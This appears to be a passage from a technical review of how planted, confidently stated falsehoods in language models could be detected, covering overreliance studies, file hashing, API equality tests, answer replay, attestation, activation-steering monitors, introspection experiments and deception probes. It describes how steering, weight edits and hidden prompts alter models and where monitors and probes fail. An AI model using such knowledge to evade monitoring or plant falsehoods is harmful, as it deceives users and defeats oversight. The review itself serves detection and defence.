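Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed people hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. The study had 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and all of them also did the task in English. They relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They generally relied less on hedged answers, and they relied most on plain ones, such as "The answer is...", which express neither certainty nor doubt.

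If plain answers are the most persuasive, an attacker doesn't need to make a model sound emphatic. Removing its hedges would be enough.

Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would accept a confident error by multiplying two rates:

reliance on strongly worded answers × share of those answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, this is 66% × 11%, or about 7%. If someone has planted a falsehood that the model always states confidently, the 11% becomes 100% for that question, and the estimate rises to 66%. The calculation assumes that people rely on true and false answers equally, which is plausible for obscure geography but less so for well-known facts.

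An AI's certainty also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 208 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their average rating was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Certainty accounted for 12% of the variation left after removing the other measured effects (partial eta squared = 0.12). Whether the advice was correct had a smaller effect, with averages of about 5.8 and 5.7 and a partial eta squared of 0.03.

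*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Removing hedges would probably make people accept more of both, including the planted falsehood.

In everyday conversations, the link between hedging and checking looks weaker. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. In about 369,000 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support or disputed the answer. After adjusting for topic, length and other factors, the probability of checking relative to accepting was only 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge. The records miss users who looked up the answer elsewhere without saying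 so, and the researchers did not assess which answers were correct. Users also had little to inspect, since 31.9% of the answers appealed to an outside authority but only 1.33% gave a web address.

### Whether users catch confident errors

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in which researchers deliberately made a chatbot give some wrong answers (Shaw and Nave, 2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*). The 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer, and could consult the chatbot if they wished. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was false.

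Reports differ on how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that people accepted them 73.2% of the time and overruled the chatbot 19.7% of the time. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. By either figure, people usually failed to catch errors in puzzles they could have checked by thinking. They would be less likely to catch a false date or drug dose, because they would have to know the fact already or look it up.

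*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a planted falsehood by instructing GPT-4 to give false information and defend it when questioned. The 77 participants used it to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Those who kept more of the false information tended to copy whole passages unedited, while those who kept less tended to read the task carefully first and revise what they pasted. Some participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot but still accepted its answer. Asking an altered model whether it is sure is therefore a poor check, particularly if the alteration also affects its explanations.

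The time limits and the instruction to use the chatbot may have made people less careful than they would be at home. But they had a search engine beside the chat window, which made checking easy.

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, while those who enjoy effortful thinking or did better on reasoning tests were less likely to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly reports that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right one. Participants who felt more familiar with the subject were also less accurate, so users may be poor judges of when they need to check.

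Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Citing sources, making inconsistencies visible and telling people which kinds of question an AI tends to get wrong all worked better. But a list of the original model's weak spots would offer little protection against a planted falsehood, because it would not include an error that someone added later.

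## Detecting an altered model from its files and answers

Users rarely notice a confident falsehood, so detection depends mostly on people who deliberately test the model. Whoever runs the model can monitor its activations, but many checks require only its files or answers.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The common procedure SHA-256 produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the developer's file, the two are therefore almost certainly identical.

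Comparing hashes is reliable only if the official hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an impostor's page can display the correct hash of the impostor's file. Digital signatures help because the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file, but not that the model is truthful or that nobody stole the key. Users also need to know which public key belongs to the real developer, because an impostor calling itself "EleuterAI" instead of EleutherAI can produce valid signatures with its own key.

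A released model comes with files besides the weights, often including a template that puts conversations into the model's input format. The template can insert a default system prompt, so a download can contain a slanted instruction even if the weights are unaltered. Anyone checking a download should therefore hash every file.

A matching hash shows only that the model's files are unaltered. A host can show a customer the right hash and still serve steered answers by changing the code that runs the model.

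### Comparing the weights

A mismatched hash shows that a file has changed, but not how. To find out, a developer can subtract the official weights from the downloaded ones, number by number, without running either model.

The pattern of differences may suggest how someone altered the model. A steering vector stored in a bias term would change only that term. A ROME edit changes a whole matrix, but in the simplified formula it adds a multiple of (v\* − Wk)kᵀ, so every row of the difference is a multiple of kᵀ. Full fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights a little.

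Such patterns don't prove intent. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, also adds a product of narrow matrices, so its changes are combinations of a few repeated rows and can resemble a set of edits. The size of the change doesn't prove intent either. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on ordinary chat data and found that after 256 steps, full fine-tuning had moved the weights 250 times as far as LoRA had. Harmless training can therefore produce large or small differences, as can malicious training.

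Compression also makes alterations harder to detect, because it stores each weight less precisely and so changes almost every number in the file. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are 0.13 apart and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.07, so a smaller alteration is hard to distinguish from rounding. The best check is to compress the official copy with the same software and settings and compare the two compressed files. If the model is unaltered and the procedure involves no randomness, they should match exactly.

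### Tracing where a model came from

When a file is openly presented as a modified model, it is useful to find out which model it descends from and how people have changed it since. In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues call this field model provenance and forensics and find its tools promising but immature.

Developers can build a watermark into the weights, such as a distinctive response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern of noise. The watermark helps identify copies of the model, but common modifications such as compression and fine-tuning can make some watermarks undetectable. A more durable watermark would not show that a model is unaltered, because it would remain after the model was altered.

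Another approach, heritage inference, compares models' weights to work out which descend from which. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees without any other records. Testing whether two models are related takes little compute, but 3,000 models make about 4.5 million pairs, and a site such as Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models a day. Current methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents and when someone deliberately hides a model's origin. One recent method needs only a model's answers, which could extend the approach to models of different designs.

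Proof of training would give the developer a cryptographic record that training followed a stated process, for example that it excluded certain data. Such a proof is currently too expensive to produce for a large model. Even if the cost falls, Casper and colleagues expect it to help with safety only in niche applications.

A review of the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 found no mention of using provenance techniques for safety, although some developers may use them without reporting it.

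### Testing a service against the original

The same model often words its answer to the same question differently each time, so a customer who compares a service's answers with the original model's needs a statistical test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that later studies use as a baseline. The tester gives the service and the original the same 25 prompts, about ten times each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt depends on how many positions contain the same token. The tester then computes

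difference = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the original's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

using averages throughout. If both sets come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the sets as within them, and the result should be close to 0. If the similarity is 0.40 within each set but 0.28 between them, the result is 0.24. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers into two random groups and recomputes the difference. Flagging a service only when its result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones gives a false-positive rate of about 5%.

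In simulations, the test's median power, or chance of flagging a model that had changed, was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and flagged 11. At their false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than one flag would be expected by chance. But the services date from summer 2024, and a flag doesn't show why the answers differ.

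Even a good test produces many false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hosts serve an altered model, and a test detects 77% of altered models but wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones. It will flag about 8 of the 10 hosts serving altered models and about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flag in seven will be correct.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs fewer requests. The researchers sent each of 100 prompts to the service once and used the original model to generate 100 answers to each prompt. They scored every answer by how unlikely its tokens were under the original model, then found where the service's answer ranked among the 100. If the service runs the same model, its answers should rank high, low and in the middle equally often, so a cluster at one end suggests a change.

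This test was good at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. Its statistical power, averaged over shares of altered answers from 0% to 100%, was between 0.86 and 0.90. It also detected fine-tuning within the first pass through the training data, but it mostly missed 8-bit compression. The models tested were from 2024. The hidden prompts changed the model's whole manner, whereas an instruction to lie about one fact would probably leave most answers looking normal.

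Differences between honest hosts are a serious problem for such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that different serving software can make the same model look like a different one. Hosts also choose their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and may add default prompts or repetition penalties.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these choices. For each answer, the tester computes

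z = (how surprising the answer is to the original − how surprising it should be on average) / standard deviation

and adjusts the assumed temperature until the z scores for the whole batch balance around 0. This removes much of the effect of a host's ordinary settings. The tester then counts answers with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The test needs 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in total, and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, its power to detect this was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, set to tolerate the same honest variation, had no power in the settings where the researchers compared the tests.

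In the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and power was 42%, 33% and zero. Tampering could be even harder to detect, because an edited or lightly steered copy may be closer to the original than an earlier release is. *API-TAIL* may also miss steering that shifts every answer slightly, because it looks for individual odd answers. All these studies tested for compression, watermarks, fine-tuning, hidden prompts or swapped models, so nobody yet knows how well the tests detect steering.

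### Watching for changes over time

A customer who has no copy of the model can still check whether a service has changed since last week. The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent services the letter "x" every hour and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate slightly even in an unchanged model, so the test compares averages. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14.

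The researchers monitored 189 services for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned. It also had difficulty detecting small LoRA changes.

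Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without log probabilities. They search for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, then request answers at the lowest temperature. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. Suppose a small alteration raises one tied token's score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only from 50% to 50.5%. At 0.01, the log-odds become 2 and the probability rises to 88%, so an answer that used to vary will usually be the same.

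On small open-weight models, this method separated changed from unchanged versions with an AUROC of 0.90, and 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. Five prompts with three answers each were enough for one check, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial services, the researchers found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice that the host had replaced the model.

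This sensitivity matters because a weight edit may slightly alter answers on subjects its maker never targeted, so a tester might detect the edit without asking about the planted falsehood. A constant steering vector should be even easier to detect because it acts on every prompt. However, the method needs a baseline from the unaltered model, so it will not flag a host that has steered the model since before the first check. It also cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary software update.

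Hosts can miss large faults in their own systems. According to the same paper, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. Regular outside checks could therefore help an honest host discover an intruder. But a host that recognises test requests can treat them differently, which weakens every check of this kind.

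### Replaying an answer

For a more exact check, the tester runs the prompt and the host's answer together through the official model and looks at which token it would have produced at each position. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

A service running at a temperature of 0 should always pick the most probable token. If it answers "Sydney" when the official model favours "Canberra" by 2.2 in log-odds, the gap is probably too large for rounding error to explain the answer. At an ordinary temperature, the official model would say "Sydney" 10% of the time, so one such answer would be weak evidence of alteration.

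Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, solve this by having the host and the tester share a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The tester can then predict each token at any temperature. Small hardware differences still caused occasional mismatches, but more than 98% of tokens agreed. The method could distinguish 4-bit compression from honest service almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting a subtler form of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

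Karvonen and colleagues tested compression and faulty settings, not steering, but their method should be well suited to detecting it. The method checks individual answers rather than averages, so it could find a single planted falsehood if the tester replays the right answer. Customers can already run these checks at a temperature of 0. Checking ordinary traffic requires the host to accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens. The tester also needs the full prompt, since even a harmless undisclosed system prompt would cause mismatches.

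Hosts could also send a compressed record of the model's activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used such records to detect 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. A matching record shows that the official model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text.

Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees but require much more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about three days. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes to reduce the work by having the host commit to each block of weights and each internal state, so that a customer can audit a run with a few proofs.

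*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out that before using such a proof, the host and customer must agree on which function the host is supposed to compute. If they agree on an altered file, the proof will confirm that the host ran the altered model correctly.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot easily read or change. The processor hashes what it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote customer check which program is running.

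Attestation can verify the code that runs an official model file as well as the file itself, but only if the hash covers everything that affects the answer, including the weights, the serving software and any system prompt. The customer also needs a trusted version of each to compare with. If the serving software is secret, a valid attestation shows that it has not changed since someone approved it, but the customer cannot tell whether the approved version contains steering code. The customer must also trust the hardware's manufacturer and the security of the hardware.

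Jin and colleagues use secure hardware for spot checks. The host records hashes and intermediate values as it runs the model, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside the secure hardware. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the records. The recomputed numbers must also match the recorded ones within a small tolerance, because different machines round differently. Steering strong enough to change an answer should usually shift the numbers by more than rounding does, although a looser tolerance would make detection less certain.

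### Questioning the model

All the checks so far test for differences from an official model, but none shows that an answer is false. To show that, a tester has to ask factual questions and compare the replies with reliable sources. The tester has to look at individual answers because an overall score is a poor way to detect falsehoods about a narrow topic.

Suppose a falsehood affects a share p of all questions. The chance that n random questions all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs

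n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p. If the falsehood affects 1 question in 1,000, this gives 2,995 questions. At 50 tokens per question and 50 per answer, they would cost about $2.25 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, so checking the answers will usually cost far more than getting them.

A tester who knows the likely topic needs fewer questions. Suppose the falsehood still affects 1 question in 1,000 overall, but all the affected questions are about vaccines, which make up 1% of the total. It then affects 1 vaccine question in 10, and 29 vaccine questions are enough for the same 95% chance. A tester with 20 suspected topics of this size could cover them all with 580 questions, still fewer than 2,995. If the real topic isn't on the list, the tester will probably find nothing.

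These figures assume that an affected question always produces the falsehood. If steering works on only 30% of attempts, the tester needs about 10,000 random questions, or 99 about vaccines. The tester must also distinguish the planted falsehood from the model's ordinary errors. If the original model gets 10% of answers wrong, a test of 3,000 questions will produce about 300 ordinary errors and only three planted ones.

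The best way to separate planted falsehoods from ordinary errors is to ask the original model the same questions, since it should make most of the same ordinary errors. A different model is less useful because ordinary errors would cause many disagreements. If both models are right 90% of the time and never make the same mistake, they will disagree on about 19% of questions, or 570 out of 3,000. In practice they may share some errors, and the comparison would miss those. It could also miss the planted falsehood if both models descend from the same altered file.

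Such comparisons can be more informative with well-chosen questions. *KBF* (2026) describes a test for swapped models that uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Many models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts may vary between attempts. Questions of intermediate difficulty could also help reveal broad steering, because weak steering can change an answer that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. They would be less useful for finding one planted falsehood about a well-known fact.

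Rephrasing a question can expose some knowledge edits. In the test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, models edited with ROME gave the planted answer to only 49% of rephrased questions. If the answers are independent, asking three rephrased questions has a 75% chance of producing a mix of planted and other answers. Questions about related facts can also expose some edits.

Neither technique reliably detects fine-tuning, which can make a falsehood consistent across many questions. A constant steering vector might also produce the same falsehood when the question is rephrased, because it acts on every version of the question.

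### Which check can find which alteration

No single practical check covers the weights, the running code and the prompt. The studies above did not test steering, so the table's entries for it are inferences from how each check works.

| Where the alteration is | Comparing files | Comparing many answers with the original's | Replaying answers on the official weights | Attestation | Factual questions |
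|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved weights | Yes, with an official copy; harder to interpret after fine-tuning or compression | Often for fine-tuning; less likely for one edited fact | Yes, if the tester replays an altered answer | Yes, if it covers the weights and the customer has the official hash | Only if a question touches the falsehood |
| Running code | No | Possibly, if the steering affects most answers | Probably, if the tester replays an altered answer | Yes, if it covers the code and someone trustworthy has reviewed it | Only if a question touches the falsehood |
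| System prompt | Only if the prompt is in a downloaded file | Often for prompts that change the model's whole manner; less likely for one false claim | Often, but a harmless hidden prompt also causes mismatches | Only if it covers the prompt and the customer can read it | Only if a question touches the falsehood |

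## Detecting steering from a model's activations

Steering applied in the running code leaves the weights file and the prompt unchanged, but it has to change the activations. Anyone who can read the activations while the model runs can look for the steering without knowing which answers are false.

### Why an added vector is detectable

Activations vary from text to text even in an unaltered model, so a detector has to tell an added vector apart from this ordinary variation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa worked out how well the best possible detector could do under a standard simplification. They treat the activation vector H as random, with an average μ that depends on the prompt and normally distributed variation around it. Steering moves the average to μ + αv and leaves the variation as it was. If the detector knows v, its best strategy is to compute the score

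s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H − μ)

and raise an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. How often this works depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here α is the steering strength and v is the steering vector. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they normally vary in each direction. The formula uses its inverse, Σ⁻¹, so a shift counts for more in a direction where the activations normally vary little. (Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio of the same name is a different quantity, which predicts how well a vector steers.)

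Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The formula then reduces to strength times length divided by that standard deviation. A vector of length 3 added at strength 2 gives 2 × 3 / 2 = 3, so steering raises the average score by three standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 5% requires a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the unsteered average. The steered average is 1.36 standard deviations above that threshold, so about 91% of steered cases exceed it.

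The detector catches much less steering when the steering is weaker or the false-positive rate must be lower. At half the strength, the ratio is 1.5 and the detector catches 44%. At full strength but with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 46%. A host that serves a million answers a day may need a rate that low, since 5% would mean 50,000 false alarms a day. Reading several tokens helps because steering usually affects many of them. Reading four tokens would double the ratio if their noise were independent, but the noise in neighbouring tokens is correlated, so the gain is smaller.

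Knowing the direction matters even more. Without v, a detector can only measure the total distance between H and μ. If the vector in this example has 4,096 dimensions, noise in the other directions hides the shift, and detection drops from 91% to about 6%, barely above the false-positive rate. Real noise differs across directions and real steering vectors may be larger, so the 6% figure doesn't predict the detection rate for real models.

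The detector also needs a good estimate of μ. Someone who can run the unaltered model on exactly the same text can subtract its activations from those being checked and see the added vector with almost no noise. The formula is for a monitor that can't do this second run.

### Models trained to report steering

A model can be trained to detect steering in its own activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models from 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect concept vectors injected into their activations and identify the concepts. They tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and identifying the right concept in 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B did worst, at 43.3%.

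In the main trials, no trained model reported an injection when there was none, but a side test on Gemma 2 9B found false-positive rates of 4% to 6%. Gemma's detection rate rose from 0% to 94% as the steering strength quadrupled. The formula predicts this kind of steep rise.

The training taught the models to recognise a family of directions rather than steering in general. Among vectors computed by other methods, Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, and at most 9% of the rest. Nobody has checked whether vectors for false answers would resemble the training vectors closely enough to be detected.

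Training also reduced the models' general ability. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less. Applying only half of the weight change raised Gemma's GSM8K score to 78.1%, but its detection rate fell from 95% to 43%.

The most important finding for confident falsehoods is that detection gave no protection. In the researchers' PopQA test, which steers a model towards one chosen wrong answer, all five of the trained models tested gave that answer more often than their unmodified versions did.

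| Model | Injections reported after training | Rise in intended wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 25.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 13.6 points |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 12.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 9.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 4.3 points |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain this partly by fluency. Under strong steering, unmodified models often write nonsense, which counts as a failed attack. The trained models stay fluent and disproportionately give the wrong answer.

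They also argue that reporting and answering use different pathways. In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turn many different vectors towards one shared direction, which produces the report. This process does not remove the original vector from the computation that produces the answer. A trained model could therefore say, if asked, that someone is steering it, and still name Sydney as Australia's capital.

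Finally, they think the fine-tuning overwrote some of what the models used to recall facts and refuse harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it.

The table fits this last explanation better than the idea that detection itself makes a model easier to steer. Gemma had the largest rise in wrong answers and the largest loss of general ability. Qwen 2.5 7B detected injections almost as well as Gemma but had the smallest rise in wrong answers. Five models are too few to settle the question, though.

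### Reporting without training

Some models report steering without being trained to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then injected vectors for single concepts and asked whether the models detected anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one failure, a model steered with the vector for "ocean" said the ocean was calm while denying that it had detected anything.

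The explanation in the prompt mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of unsteered trials and 42% of steered ones. Only 2 of the 50 steered replies showed signs of detecting the injected concept.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. They steered the model during the first part of a conversation, then removed the steering vector before asking whether one had been injected, so the model could not simply be reacting to ongoing steering. When asked without any background information, it almost always said no. After reading a document on how a model might detect an injected vector, it gave "yes" a probability of 39.9% when a vector had been injected.

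Two later studies used other open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues' *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) tested six vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The table shows the main results, but its rows are only roughly comparable because the studies measured different things.

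| Study | Model | Reported when steered | Reported when not steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0 of 100 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, bare question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on where they injected | 0 of 30 trials |
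| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on where they injected | 0 of 50 trials |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B, blank image | 44.7% | 3 of 972 trials |

The false-positive counts look excellent, but some come from few trials. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

The reports also depend heavily on the prompt. Across 24 prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found accuracies from 50%, which is chance, to 84%. The document that helped their main model lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Gemma's detection rate also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%, when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the blank image with a picture of an unrelated object. Among their other models, Qwen3.5-4B reported 2.7% of injections, while InternVL3.5-8B reported an injection for 150 of 151 pictures when nothing had been injected.

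Models that report an injection often can't identify the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and about three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". They conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is.

Some models that appear to detect steering may only have become more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift fully explained its apparent detection of injections. Lederman and Mahowald found a weaker shift in Qwen3-235B. At one setting, the steered model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so they think some real detection remains.

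Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass earlier tests by reacting to anything unusual, because every trial with an injection was also an unusual trial. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections, and still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer. A model that reports anything unusual could still be useful to its host, but an unusual system prompt might trigger a report as easily as a steering vector.

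Models also seem to carry more information about steering than they report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the model's provisional answer at each layer and found that "yes" approached 100% late in the computation, then fell sharply in the last few layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a possible cause in Gemma3-27B. Some features of the activations respond to an injected vector by suppressing the features that make the model say no by default. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A monitor that reads the activations could use this information even when the model's answer omits it.

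None of these studies steered a model towards a false answer. An injected thought about bread stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation. Models may be less likely to report being steered from "Canberra" to "Sydney" in an answer about Australia, because Sydney fits the conversation much better.

### Monitors that read the activations

A separate program can monitor the activations without questioning the model. The closest test to date is *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, November 2026), which trained decorative photo borders that make a vision-language model compute roughly the activations a steering vector would produce. Steering normally requires control of the model or its code. Here the attacker needs a copy of the model to make the border, but can then send the bordered image to someone else's copy. One border lowered the accuracy of two related models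 on mathematics and coding tests by 21 to 39 points, with almost no increase in invalid answers.

The researchers' monitor takes the inner product of the activations with a chosen direction and raises an alarm when the result leaves its normal range. They set that range for a 5% false alarm rate and tested the monitor on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 96 new prompts. When the chosen direction was the one an image border had been made to imitate, the monitor raised an alarm on 91% to 100% of prompts. With random directions, the median alarm rate was between 6% and 49%, depending on the border. With a border of random noise, the monitor raised an alarm on at most 7% of prompts, so it was responding to the steering and not just to an odd image.

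A defender who knows the steering direction can also use it to undo the steering. Bissenali and colleagues held the activations along that direction at their normal level while the model read the image and wrote its reply. With an image border that induced an "evil" persona, this cut harmful replies from 66.6% to 4.9%. With a border that made the model refuse ordinary questions about pictures, it raised accuracy from 4.2% to 57.8%, compared with 65.6% normally. When there was no attack, it changed almost nothing.

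A host worried about falsehoods usually won't know the steering direction. Ying and colleagues found that models have both general and subject-specific truth directions, so the host might have to monitor many of them. If 100 independent monitors each have a 5% false-positive rate, at least one will go off on 99% of normal answers. To bring the combined rate back to 5%, each monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. In the earlier example with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, that stricter threshold lowers the detection rate from 91% to 39%.

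Monitors also have blind spots, because an attack can change what a model does while some of the readings still look normal.

### Deception probes

Instead of looking for the added vector, a host could look for signs that the model is saying something it represents as false. A deception probe is a classifier fitted to activations from honest and deceptive text. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the usual form:

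P(deceptive | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

where h is the activation vector, w and b are values learned from the examples, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result to a probability. The host flags a reply when this probability passes a threshold.

In 2025 tests, such probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. A high AUROC can still go with a poor detection rate, because it covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), published in October, shows how large the difference can be. The researchers took transcripts of Gemini models working as agents, ran them through GLM-4.7-Flash and applied probes to its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979:

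- With a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification.
- With a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 18.9%.

A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9% at a 2% false-positive rate. These false-positive rates are per turn, so at 2%, an honest 20-turn conversation would set off at least one false alarm about a third of the time if errors were independent.

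Probes can also fail outright on new kinds of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, for models prompted to deceive, and below-chance results for a model trained with rewards. The paper points to an ambiguity in how some of these probes are trained. If every training example comes from a task that calls for the truth, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe could learn to recognise either. When an instruction calls for a lie, a probe that learned to recognise the answer the task calls for will rate the lie as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly reports failures on role-play, after testing eight earlier probes on a persona that states falsehoods.

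Steered falsehoods may be even harder to detect. Marks and Tegmark made models label false statements as true by shifting their activations. If steering makes a model represent Sydney as Australia's capital, a deception probe may find no mismatch between what the model represents and what it says. The same vector could also shift the probe's reading directly. The tests above used models that were instructed, trained or otherwise pressured to deceive, so the error rates for steered models are unknown. A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and the consistency of its repeated answers could also signal steering, but this hasn't been tested on steered models either.

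### Who can run these tools

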